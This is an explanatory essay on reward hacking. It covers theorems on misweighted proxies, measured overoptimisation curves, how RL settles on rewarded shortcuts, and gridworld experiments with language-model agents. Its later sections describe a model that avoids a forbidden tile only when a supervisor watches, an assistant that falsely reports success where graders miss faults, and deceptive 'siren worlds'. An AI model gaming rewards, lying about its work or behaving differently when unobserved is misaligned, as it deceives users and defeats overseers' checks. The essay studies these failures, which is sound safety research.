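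The third theorem covers proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but weigh the attributes differently than people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Cross and colleagues show that if the set of feasible states is bounded, every state on the frontier is the unique maximum of some such proxy. A badly weighted proxy can therefore lower true value to that of the worst state on the frontier. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant optimises for both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction but could still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

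In Neth's example, the proxy 2x + y gives x twice the weight of y. Its maximum is at about (3.74, 2.74), where true value is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. Optimisation would end in the corner, where true value is 4.25, only if the proxy gave x at least 19 times the weight of y. Omitting y does far more harm here than moderately misjudging its importance, although such a misjudgement could do more harm on a frontier with a different shape.

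Cross and colleagues say they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They call the spiked proxy unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to agree well with human values. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need to assume something about which functions training favours. An obvious assumption is that it favours simple functions, but the probability could then be almost anything, depending on the definition of simplicity.

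### Whether a search would find the harmful maximum

The theorems so far assume that the optimiser reaches or approaches the proxy's maximum, but training by small steps may not. This matters for the thin spike, which stands at one of the worst states, where trimming has made the surrounding area flat. If the spike is thin enough, a search that moves only when its score rises can't get onto it from outside, so the spike's basin is no wider than its base. Training that started at a random state from the same distribution as the test states would then reach the catastrophe with probability below β.

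Almost everywhere else, the search would climb the trimmed version of true value. It could still stall at a poor peak, but only because true value had poor peaks of its own, so the theorem doesn't describe a stalled system. The theorem applies better to an agent that already has the spiked function as its goal and can compare distant plans, since such an agent doesn't have to reach the spike by small steps.

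The argument about omitted attributes carries over better to a local search because it relies on only a small exchange. If the search can change two attributes in one step, a state with an omitted attribute above its floor isn't even a local optimum of the proxy. If it can change only one at a time, it may get stuck. At (3.32, 3.32) in Neth's example, raising x alone would break the resource limit, and lowering y alone would leave the proxy unchanged, so the search would stop at the state with the highest true value. Real training adjusts a network's parameters, which may affect many attributes at once, so the theorem doesn't establish which exchanges a small step makes possible.

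### Why almost every proxy can mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other. This definition doesn't assume that a search reaches a maximum. A search that moves from the policy with the higher true reward to the one with the higher proxy lowers the true reward, even if it stalls immediately afterwards. The step from option 1 to option 2 in the ten-option row is an example.

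In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans, although it gives some plans equal scores when their true values differ. This proxy is *unhackable*, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

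Even this safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic and earns 1 on both scores. Another policy cleans both the attic and the kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.8, so the worse policy has the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every probabilistic policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and small changes to a policy can shift those frequencies in many directions. If the weights for two rewards are essentially different, some shift raises one reward and lowers the other. This remains true when only policies that already score well on the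 proxy are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards always exists.

The definition is strict, since one badly ranked pair of policies is enough, however small the difference and however unlikely the search is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, which starts from a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy. If the starting state in Neth's example stands in for the base policy, optimising x from (3, 3) counts as hacking, but optimising it from (2, 2) doesn't.

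### The measured rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation requires many judgements of true value, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 series language models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

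They compared two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with no further training. They measured distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies' output probabilities. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly: it is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

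- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α mainly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β mainly determines how strongly it bends downwards. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

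Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and fell more gently. More data helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference. The larger of two models started with a better gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance. In these experiments, a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early would have.

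Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves using four variants of Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is true value plus noise, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing large positive errors. If true value X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed, on average only a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of any proxy gain is a gain in true value, or half if the variances are equal. True value still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall.

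The *extremal* variant of Goodhart's law can lower the true value. As optimisation continues, the policy produces answers unlike those that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues thought this was the main cause of the decline. In the *causal* variant, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In the *adversarial* variant, the policy manipulates the proxy. The researchers considered their models too weak for that and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

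The design left out one source of error, since people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, so removing the explicit reward model doesn't remove overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it either. However, a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact form of the formula may not mean much.

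Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. More optimisation can still help while K is smaller than log M. Once K exceeds log M, the data can't support any further gain, and optimising harder risks lowering the true reward.

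Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. Returns diminish quickly under either logarithmic fit: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new policy, so their searches couldn't stall as training can.

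### Sudden shifts as systems become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found behaviour that may be harder for developers to catch in time than the smooth declines in these experiments. They wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They then trained agents on these proxies with reinforcement learning and measured how true reward changed with the size of the agents' neural networks.

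In one simulation, cars had to merge onto a busy highway, and the agent controlled some of them. The true goal included a short average commute, but the proxy used average speed instead. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars could not complete their commutes.

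True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour:

| Fault in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured in only part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least harm, as in the calculation with 2x + y, though nine hand-written proxies are too few to establish a rule. In the Atari game, true reward didn't drop as networks grew when the proxy had the wrong weights, but it eventually fell with longer training. Greater capability could also help. When another proxy in the same game rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew more skilfully and scored more points.

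On the highway, agents with small networks scored worse on the proxy but served people better. The comparison doesn't show whether those networks couldn't represent the blocking strategy or training failed to find it. If training got stuck at merging, a better search would have found blocking and caused the harm. A developer who tested only the small networks would have had little warning, because the proxies and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, according to Pan and colleagues.

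In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that the danger comes from extreme competence. They study objectives that score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and do no great harm. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit it, and the result would probably contain little that people value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when the superintelligent robot's outcome is much worse than the untrained robot's, a fixed proxy is safe to maximise only if the designer has conveyed an enormous amount of information about human preferences.

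Their agent knows its environment and always picks the policy with the highest proxy reward, so it can't stall either. They also prove that limiting its capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A stall also limits optimisation, but it can happen at a good point, such as option 6 in the ten-option row, or a bad one, such as option 2.

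## How reinforcement learning settles on a rewarded shortcut

Many stalls in reinforcement learning begin with a behaviour that is easy to find and earns part of the reward. Training makes this behaviour more common, so the model tries alternatives less often and gets less evidence about them. Eventually it may stop improving, even though a small shift towards a better behaviour would still raise the score. A single choice between three actions is enough to show how this happens.

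### The push on each action

Suppose a model keeps a number θ(a), called a logit, for each action a, and picks that action with probability

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ_b e^θ(b)

This rule, called *softmax*, turns any set of numbers into probabilities. If action a earns reward r(a), the average reward is J = Σ_b π(b)r(b). Raising θ(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces every other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by the corresponding reward and adding them up gives the effect on the average:

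∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a)(r(a) − J)

Gradient ascent changes each logit by this amount times a step size. An action's logit therefore changes a lot only if the action's reward differs from the average and the model already chooses that action fairly often.

A hypothetical coding model can write a working program (the intended action), write code that passes only the easy tests (the shortcut), or do nothing. It has nearly settled on the shortcut, and its average reward is 0.598.

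| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.0020 |
| Intended action | 0.01 | 1 | 0.402 | 0.0040 |
| Doing nothing | 0.01 | 0 | −0.598 | −0.0060 |

Training pushes the policy toward the intended action twice as strongly as toward the shortcut, so the shortcut isn't a local optimum. Exact gradient ascent with a step size of 0.4 would make the two equally likely after about 500 steps.

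That result depends on how often the model does nothing. If doing nothing had a probability of 0.02 and the shortcut 0.97, the average reward would fall to 0.592. The shortcut's reward would then exceed the average by more, and its push would be 0.0078, compared with 0.0041 for the intended action. Training would at first make the intended action rarer, even though it earns the highest reward.

### What a group of four samples shows

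A language model has too many possible answers for training to compute the exact gradient, so training estimates it from samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method for language models, samples a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

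With the probabilities in the table, groups of four turn out as follows:

| What the group contains | Chance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shortcut | 92.2% | None, since all four rewards are equal |
| Doing nothing at least once, but never the intended action | 3.8% | Makes the shortcut more likely |
| The intended action at least once | 3.9% | Makes the intended action more likely |

Dividing by the spread also makes large and small gaps in reward count the same. If one attempt in four does nothing, it scores 1.7 standard deviations below the group's average, and each shortcut scores 0.6 above. If one attempt in four is the intended action, it scores 1.7 above, and each shortcut scores 0.6 below. The two kinds of group are equally common here, so their effects on the shortcut cancel on average and the intended action still gains. Sampling makes progress depend on rare events, but the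 conclusion from the exact gradient still holds.

A probability of 1% isn't a serious obstacle. An update that used 16 such groups, or 64 samples, would include the intended action nearly half the time. But a behaviour that takes several steps can be much rarer. If it takes five steps and the model picks the right action 10% of the time at each step, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A run of 200 updates with 64 samples each would have only about a 12% chance of including it even once.

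### Slow escape from near-certainty

Even with exact gradients, escaping a rewarded shortcut can be very slow. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that training on a single choice always reaches the best action eventually. After t steps, the average reward is within 1/(c²t) of the best, where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. This bound is 100/t if c is 0.1 and 1,000,000/t if c is 0.001.

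They illustrate the effect of the starting point with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. In both runs, the worst action starts with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the best action starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, and the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. In the other run, those two probabilities are swapped. Training then pushes the second-best action up more than four times as strongly as the best one. The second-best action takes over most of the probability that the worst action loses and holds it until the policy escapes, which takes more than 7,000 steps.

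*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls the mechanism self-trapping. Actions worse than the shortcut pull the average reward below the shortcut's own. Because the model chooses the shortcut nearly all the time, the shortcut's logit grows at almost the full rate, while the best action's tiny probability slows the growth of its logit.

Mei and Osband's remedy reduces the influence of below-average actions, especially rare ones. The simplest version ignores them. In the coding example, this would leave the push on the intended action at 0.0040 but change the push on the shortcut from 0.0020 to −0.0039, so the intended action would gain on the shortcut almost four times as fast. They prove that their method reaches the best policy when each action in each situation has its own logit. They also give an example in which situations share parameters, as in a neural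 network, and the method can stop at an inferior policy. In a test with a small network labelling handwritten digits, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient.

Training can take far longer on tasks with many steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct problems in which the number of training steps grows faster than exponentially with the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients and a favourable start. These problems are worst cases, like the slowest climbs in the NK model.

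### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The push also depends on how much the rewards differ. Suppose a reward model in the coding example gave the intended action 0.61, the shortcut 0.60 and doing nothing 0.59. It would rank every pair correctly, yet the push on the intended action would be only 0.0001, a fortieth of its previous size.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* develops this point into a theory. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. The paper instead studies *reward variance*, which measures how much scores vary among answers the current policy is likely to produce. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1/∛V, where V is the reward variance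 at the start of training. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

For simplified policies with a separate logit for each answer, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer much higher than all the others. A reward model that works well for one language model may also produce a flat reward landscape for another, because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write.

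To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement to supply the true reward. They compared five ordinary proxies with an artificial one that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers similar scores. On answers from the starting model, the ordinary proxies ranked about 59% to 66% of pairs correctly, and their reward variance was three to six times that of the artificial proxy. The artificial proxy raised the true reward much more slowly, despite its perfect accuracy. For the first couple of passes through the data, one ordinary proxy did better than training directly on the true reward, which also had a lower variance than that proxy. With longer training, though, an inaccurate proxy's gains in true reward levelled off sooner and could reverse.

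This result may matter more for language models than the theory of near-certain policies because, as the same paper notes, language models rarely give nearly all their probability to one output. But a model can word its answers in many ways and still take the same shortcut each time. If the shortcut earns the same reward whatever the wording, the reward variance is low even though the text varies. GRPO offsets small differences in score within a group by dividing by the spread of the rewards, but this can't help when all the rewards are equal.

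### Training language models in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for this kind of settling in language models. They adapted test environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent moves around a small board. In each environment, the agent receives an observed reward, which is the proxy, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted and stands in for true value.

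The language model receives the board as a grid of characters. The prompt specifies which symbol represents the model and that it can move up, down, left or right, but doesn't mention the goal or the rewards. At each step, the model writes out its reasoning and chooses a move, for up to 50 moves per episode. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO with groups of four and a small KL penalty.

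All four sizes scored badly before training. In one environment, where the model must get around a patch of lava that has moved since training, every size learned to do well. In the three others, training usually ended at a poor behaviour. The results for the larger models in two of them were approximately as follows (the 7B figures for Absent Supervisor are from the two runs out of three that made progress):

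| Environment | Model | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7B | −24 → +22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race | 14B | −35 → +22 | −29 → 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7B | −50 → +25 | −56 → +10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −63 → +40 | −63 → +25 |

Hidden reward rose in every row, so training improved true value. But it rose less than observed reward and ended well below the best possible hidden score, which is about 50 in Boat Race and, by Çağatan and Zhao's estimate, about 40 in Absent Supervisor.

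Çağatan and Zhao attribute all three failures to poor exploration. They argue that the models are competent enough to pursue the nearest reward and so settle on it before they discover anything better. Whether this explains a failure depends on how the observed reward for the intended behaviour would have compared with the reward for the shortcut, and the result is different in each of the three environments. If the intended behaviour would have earned more, the search stalled; otherwise, finding it wouldn't have been enough.

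### Island Navigation, where the best score is the right one

In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without walking into the water. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, and the episode ends if it enters the water. The intended behaviour earns about 46, more than anything else the agent can do, but the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models learned to walk into the water.

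The models' reasoning showed that they mistook water for the goal, perhaps because reaching either one ends the episode. The reward reinforced this mistake, because a model that drowns after two moves scores −2, while one that wanders for all 50 moves scores −50. If three attempts in a group end in drowning and the fourth wanders for all 50 moves, GRPO makes drowning more likely. Wandering plays the same role here as doing nothing does in the coding example.

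This behaviour is hard to leave, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model starts to head inland in a few episodes, and each of those episodes either reaches the goal for a reward of 46 or uses up all 50 moves for a reward of −50. The average reward rises only if more than half of them reach the goal. A model that is just beginning to explore is unlikely to do that well, so GRPO will tend to discourage exploration before the model learns to reach the goal often enough.

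Leike and colleagues treat the observed reward here as identical to what the designers wanted, and the right behaviour does earn the highest score. However, a robot that quickly destroys itself scores higher than one that gets lost, and few owners would agree with that ranking. Like the distance score in Lehman and Stanley's maze, the reward is highest for the best behaviour but leads the search away from it.

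The 14B model did better, but only one of its three runs reached about +45 by walking to the goal. That run shows that a model of this size can escape the stall, but gives little idea of how often it would.

### Boat Race, where two behaviours tie

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track. It gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 for each move. The trained models instead moved back and forth on a single arrow tile. The hidden reward counts clockwise moves minus anticlockwise ones, so this behaviour scores about 0.

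Under the rules, sailing laps earns no more observed reward than the loop, although Çağatan and Zhao describe laps as the best strategy, which the models never sampled. The board printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) has a track of eight tiles, with arrows and plain corners alternating. Entering an arrow earns 3 points and each move loses 1. A lap takes eight moves and enters four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. One round of the loop takes two moves and enters one arrow, so it earns 3 − 2 = 1. Both earn half a point per move, or 25 in 50 moves. Leike and colleagues also say that the loop earns the same as sailing round the track.

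Çağatan and Zhao list a maximum observed reward of about 50, an estimate based on the 2017 paper. That fits the original episodes of 100 moves, but their own episodes have only 50, which implies a lower maximum. Another of their tests supports this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that they hadn't trained on the gridworlds, sailed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.4 but an observed reward of only 24.1, barely above the trained models' 22.

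Boat Race is therefore a plateau for the proxy. After entering an arrow, the agent can go forward to the next corner or back to the last one. Both moves reduce the reward by 1, and from either corner the next arrow is one move away. An agent that had been moving back and forth and tried a few laps would get no more reward, so training would not favour the laps. Which behaviour it learns depends on which it happens to try first and on small differences in how reliably it carries out each one. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes a trained network's parameters in small steps while keeping its performance about the same. The method exposed a reward-hacking strategy in one of the safety gridworlds.

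Ties like this may be common in language model training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward has to summarise many qualities in one score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a check of only the final answer can't distinguish a careful derivation from a guess with invented reasoning. If the guess is easier to learn, training may settle on it even though the reward doesn't favour it.

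The game that inspired Boat Race had a different fault. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players try to finish quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but on average scored 20% more than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) describes the fault as a change in the optimal policy. Finishing the race would have lowered the agent's score, so it had not simply stalled before reaching the intended behaviour.

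### Absent Supervisor, where the proxy prefers the exploit

Absent Supervisor has the same kind of fault as CoastRunners. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. A short route crosses a forbidden tile, where the agent loses another 30 if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The hidden reward subtracts the 30 whenever the agent crosses the tile, because the designers want it to take the long route whether or not anyone is watching.

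An agent earns the highest observed reward by taking the long route when the supervisor is present and the short one when the supervisor is absent. The short route saves only a few moves, so the exploit raises the observed reward only slightly, but each use incurs a penalty of 30 in the hidden reward.

The 14B model seems to have learned this policy. An agent that always crossed the tile would incur an average penalty of 15, so its observed reward could not average more than 35. The 14B model reached about 40, so it must have avoided the tile in many of the episodes with a supervisor. Its hidden reward was about 15 lower, as it would be if the model crossed the tile in every episode without a supervisor. The 7B model's scores of 25 and 10 fit a simpler policy of always taking the short route.

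The 14B model did better than the 7B model by both measures, since it avoided the tile half the time. But only the 14B model behaved differently when a supervisor was watching. Moving from its policy to the one the designers wanted would lower the proxy score, so better exploration would not produce the intended policy. A 7B run that explored more successfully would probably learn the same policy as the 14B model.

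### Remedies that failed

Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training. Because the failures in the three environments have different causes, the same negative result can mean different things in each.

GRPO compares whole episodes, so it can't isolate which moves earned the reward. A related method, GiGPO, also compares different moves made from the same position. Training with it led to the same behaviours as GRPO in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation. The Island Navigation result is evidence about a stall, because if none of the sampled episodes reaches the goal, comparing their moves more precisely can't reveal how to reach it.

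Two other changes were meant to encourage the model to try something new. One was a prompt that told it to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The other was a record of its last ten moves instead of two, so that it could notice repetition. Çağatan and Zhao report results for Absent Supervisor, where the prompt made the model explore more at first, but the model still settled on the short route once it found it. The longer record didn't help either. Because the proxy rewards the exploit in Absent Supervisor, neither result shows that such changes would fail in an environment like Island Navigation.

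They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. A small bonus did not change the poor behaviours, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

In theory, an entropy bonus should help. Mei and colleagues prove that it greatly speeds up training with exact gradients, although the final policy still takes inferior actions some of the time. In the coding example, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 would add about 0.0045 to the push on the intended action, doubling it. But it would add the same amount to the push on doing nothing, because the bonus depends only on how rare an action is. Most of a language model's enormous number of rare outputs are useless, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that entropy bonuses often bring little improvement in text generation for this reason. The bonus also suits the gridworlds poorly, because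 it varies individual words, while the model must stick to a different route for many moves to find the goal.

### How far the gridworld results reach

These experiments are small, with boards of at most a hundred tiles and trained models of at most 14 billion parameters. The 7B model had three runs in each environment, and the 14B model had three runs in each of two environments. The 14B runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor needed too much compute to finish, so Çağatan and Zhao report them before they had fully converged. Groups of four are also small, and rare behaviours would appear more often in larger ones. The experiments don't show how often much larger training runs stall in the same way.

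The explanation in terms of competence is uncertain too. Before training, the models scored close to −50 or worse in Absent Supervisor, which suggests that they rarely reached the goal. They must have learned to pursue it during training. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require initial competence, is that they kept the first behaviour that earned more reward than aimless movement, as in the coding example.

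Çağatan and Zhao also tested four larger models that had no gridworld training, and the results suggest which of these problems might disappear with better models. All four, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, nearly solved Island Navigation, with average scores between 43.7 and 46. A model that is so likely to reach the goal from the start does not need to escape from the water, because training would reinforce what it already does.

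Results on Boat Race were mixed. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps, but GPT-5-mini went back and forth, in one episode even after noting in its reasoning that it was doing so. Model size can't explain the whole difference, because Qwen3-235B-Instruct is the same size as the Thinking version and had a hidden reward of −9. An instruction in the prompt to complete laps raised its hidden reward to 22. When two behaviours earn the same reward, an instruction can determine which one a model chooses, at least before further training.

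In Absent Supervisor, all four models preferred the short route across the forbidden tile whether or not the supervisor was present, and their hidden rewards were 13 to 17 points below their observed ones. They could find the goal, but that didn't make them avoid the tile. Further training on the observed reward would penalise crossing it only when the supervisor was present.

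## Trained behaviour that looks aligned and is not

Without the hidden reward in Absent Supervisor, nobody could have told from the scores that the 14B model probably avoided the forbidden tile only when a supervisor was present. Developers of real AI systems have no hidden reward. They see how a model behaves in training and in tests, where something is usually scoring it, and have to infer how it behaves elsewhere. Two policies that act alike wherever a grader scores them earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one, even if one of them would start deceiving people as soon as the grading stopped.

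### A tie that a faulty grader breaks

Suppose a coding assistant completes 80% of its tasks and reports success or failure after each one. It receives a reward of 1 for a working program, 0.4 for admitting a failure, and 0 for a false report of success that the grader catches. If it always reports honestly, its average reward is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88.

A reward-seeking assistant reports whatever it expects the grader to reward. If the grader catches every false report, this assistant admits every failure and earns 0.88, just as the honest assistant does. The two differ only when no grader is present. Let u be the probability that an assistant falsely reports success on a failed task in that situation. For the honest assistant, u is 0. For the reward-seeking assistant, training doesn't determine u, because no reward depends on it. The reward-seeking assistant is therefore on a plateau rather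 than a peak, since changing u doesn't change the score.

The difference matters to users. If they value a false report at −1 and every other outcome at its reward, the average value of ungraded work is 0.88 − 0.28u, which falls to 0.6 when u is 1.

Real graders make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are predictable. Suppose that in half of the failed tasks the tests don't cover the fault, so a false report of success earns the full reward of 1, and that the assistant can tell which tasks these are. Let q be the probability of a false report on those tasks, and p the probability on the other failed tasks. The average reward is then

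0.88 − 0.04p + 0.06q

Honesty, with p and q both at 0, is no longer a local optimum, since any small rise in q raises the reward. A climb ends at p = 0 and q = 1, where the assistant lies exactly when the grader can't catch it and earns 0.94. Among graded behaviours, this is a local optimum because a small change to either probability would lower the score, and no other local optimum has a higher score.

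| Assistant | Reward, perfect grader | Reward, faulty grader | Value to users with no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Reward-seeking | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.60 to 0.88 |

If the developers repair the grader, the formula becomes 0.88 − 0.04p − 0.04q. Further training brings q back to 0, and the false reports disappear from graded work. But the score still does not depend on u, so training has not pushed u in either direction.

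A reward-seeking assistant that predicts its grader correctly never gets less reward than an honest one, because it can be honest whenever honesty gets the most reward. Any grader mistake it can predict gives it an advantage, however rare.

The example treats p, q and u as separate settings, but a neural network uses the same parameters for graded and ungraded work, so training that lowers p and q will tend to lower u as well. If nothing in the model's input distinguishes graded from ungraded work, the model has to behave the same way in both. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the model can tell when its work is being graded.

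### Searching for what looks good

In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described a more extreme version of this problem, in which the search covers whole futures. Suppose people ask a superintelligent but malicious AI to design future worlds, and they will bring about any world that passes their inspection. The AI must honestly describe each world and how to build it, so it can choose only which worlds to present. It would look for a *siren world*, which inspectors find irresistible but which contains terrible suffering they won't find. Any inspection is far simpler than a world, so the AI would have plenty of room to hide the suffering.

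The malicious AI is in the story only to show that siren worlds exist. If they do, a mechanical search through all possible worlds for those that do best on inspection could find one even if nobody intended harm. Armstrong also described *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil but score highly because everything in them is there to impress the inspectors. A world designed to be good would probably score lower, because it would use some of its resources for things that inspectors never notice.

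A search that picks the highest-scoring plan can end up with a deceptive one, even if good plans greatly outnumber deceptive ones because making people happy is simpler than making them miserable and hiding it. Their greater number does help if the search picks at random among the plans that pass inspection. But suppose that one plan in 10,000 is excellent and scores 95 out of 100 with inspectors, one in 100 million is a fake that scores 99, and all the others score lower. A search of 100,000 random plans will almost certainly include an excellent one and has only a 0.1% chance of including a fake. A search of a billion plans will include about ten fakes and will pick one of them, even though excellent plans are 10,000 times as common.

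Adding more inspections doesn't change this. If a second check follows the first, the search selects for worlds that pass both, and the top-ranked worlds are still those that score best on the two checks combined. A stricter check helps if passing it without being good is harder than being good, but the inspectors would have to know that this is true of their check.

Training moves by small steps, whereas Armstrong's search compares all possible outcomes. A rare deceptive option surrounded by low scores would be as hard for training to reach as the thin spikes in the proofs by Cross and colleagues. But training can reach behaviour that pleases the grader gradually. In the coding example, each small increase in false reporting raises the score slightly, so a local search can keep moving in that direction.

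### A test that separates the two policies

An honest assistant and a reward-seeking one should react differently to new information about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this difference to measure reward-seeking. It treats a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change, where "beliefs" are claims the model acts on as if they were true.

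Simpler tests are unreliable. Some models write down their thoughts about graders. One was asked for a random odd number and also given stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But a model can act on such beliefs without writing anything about them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

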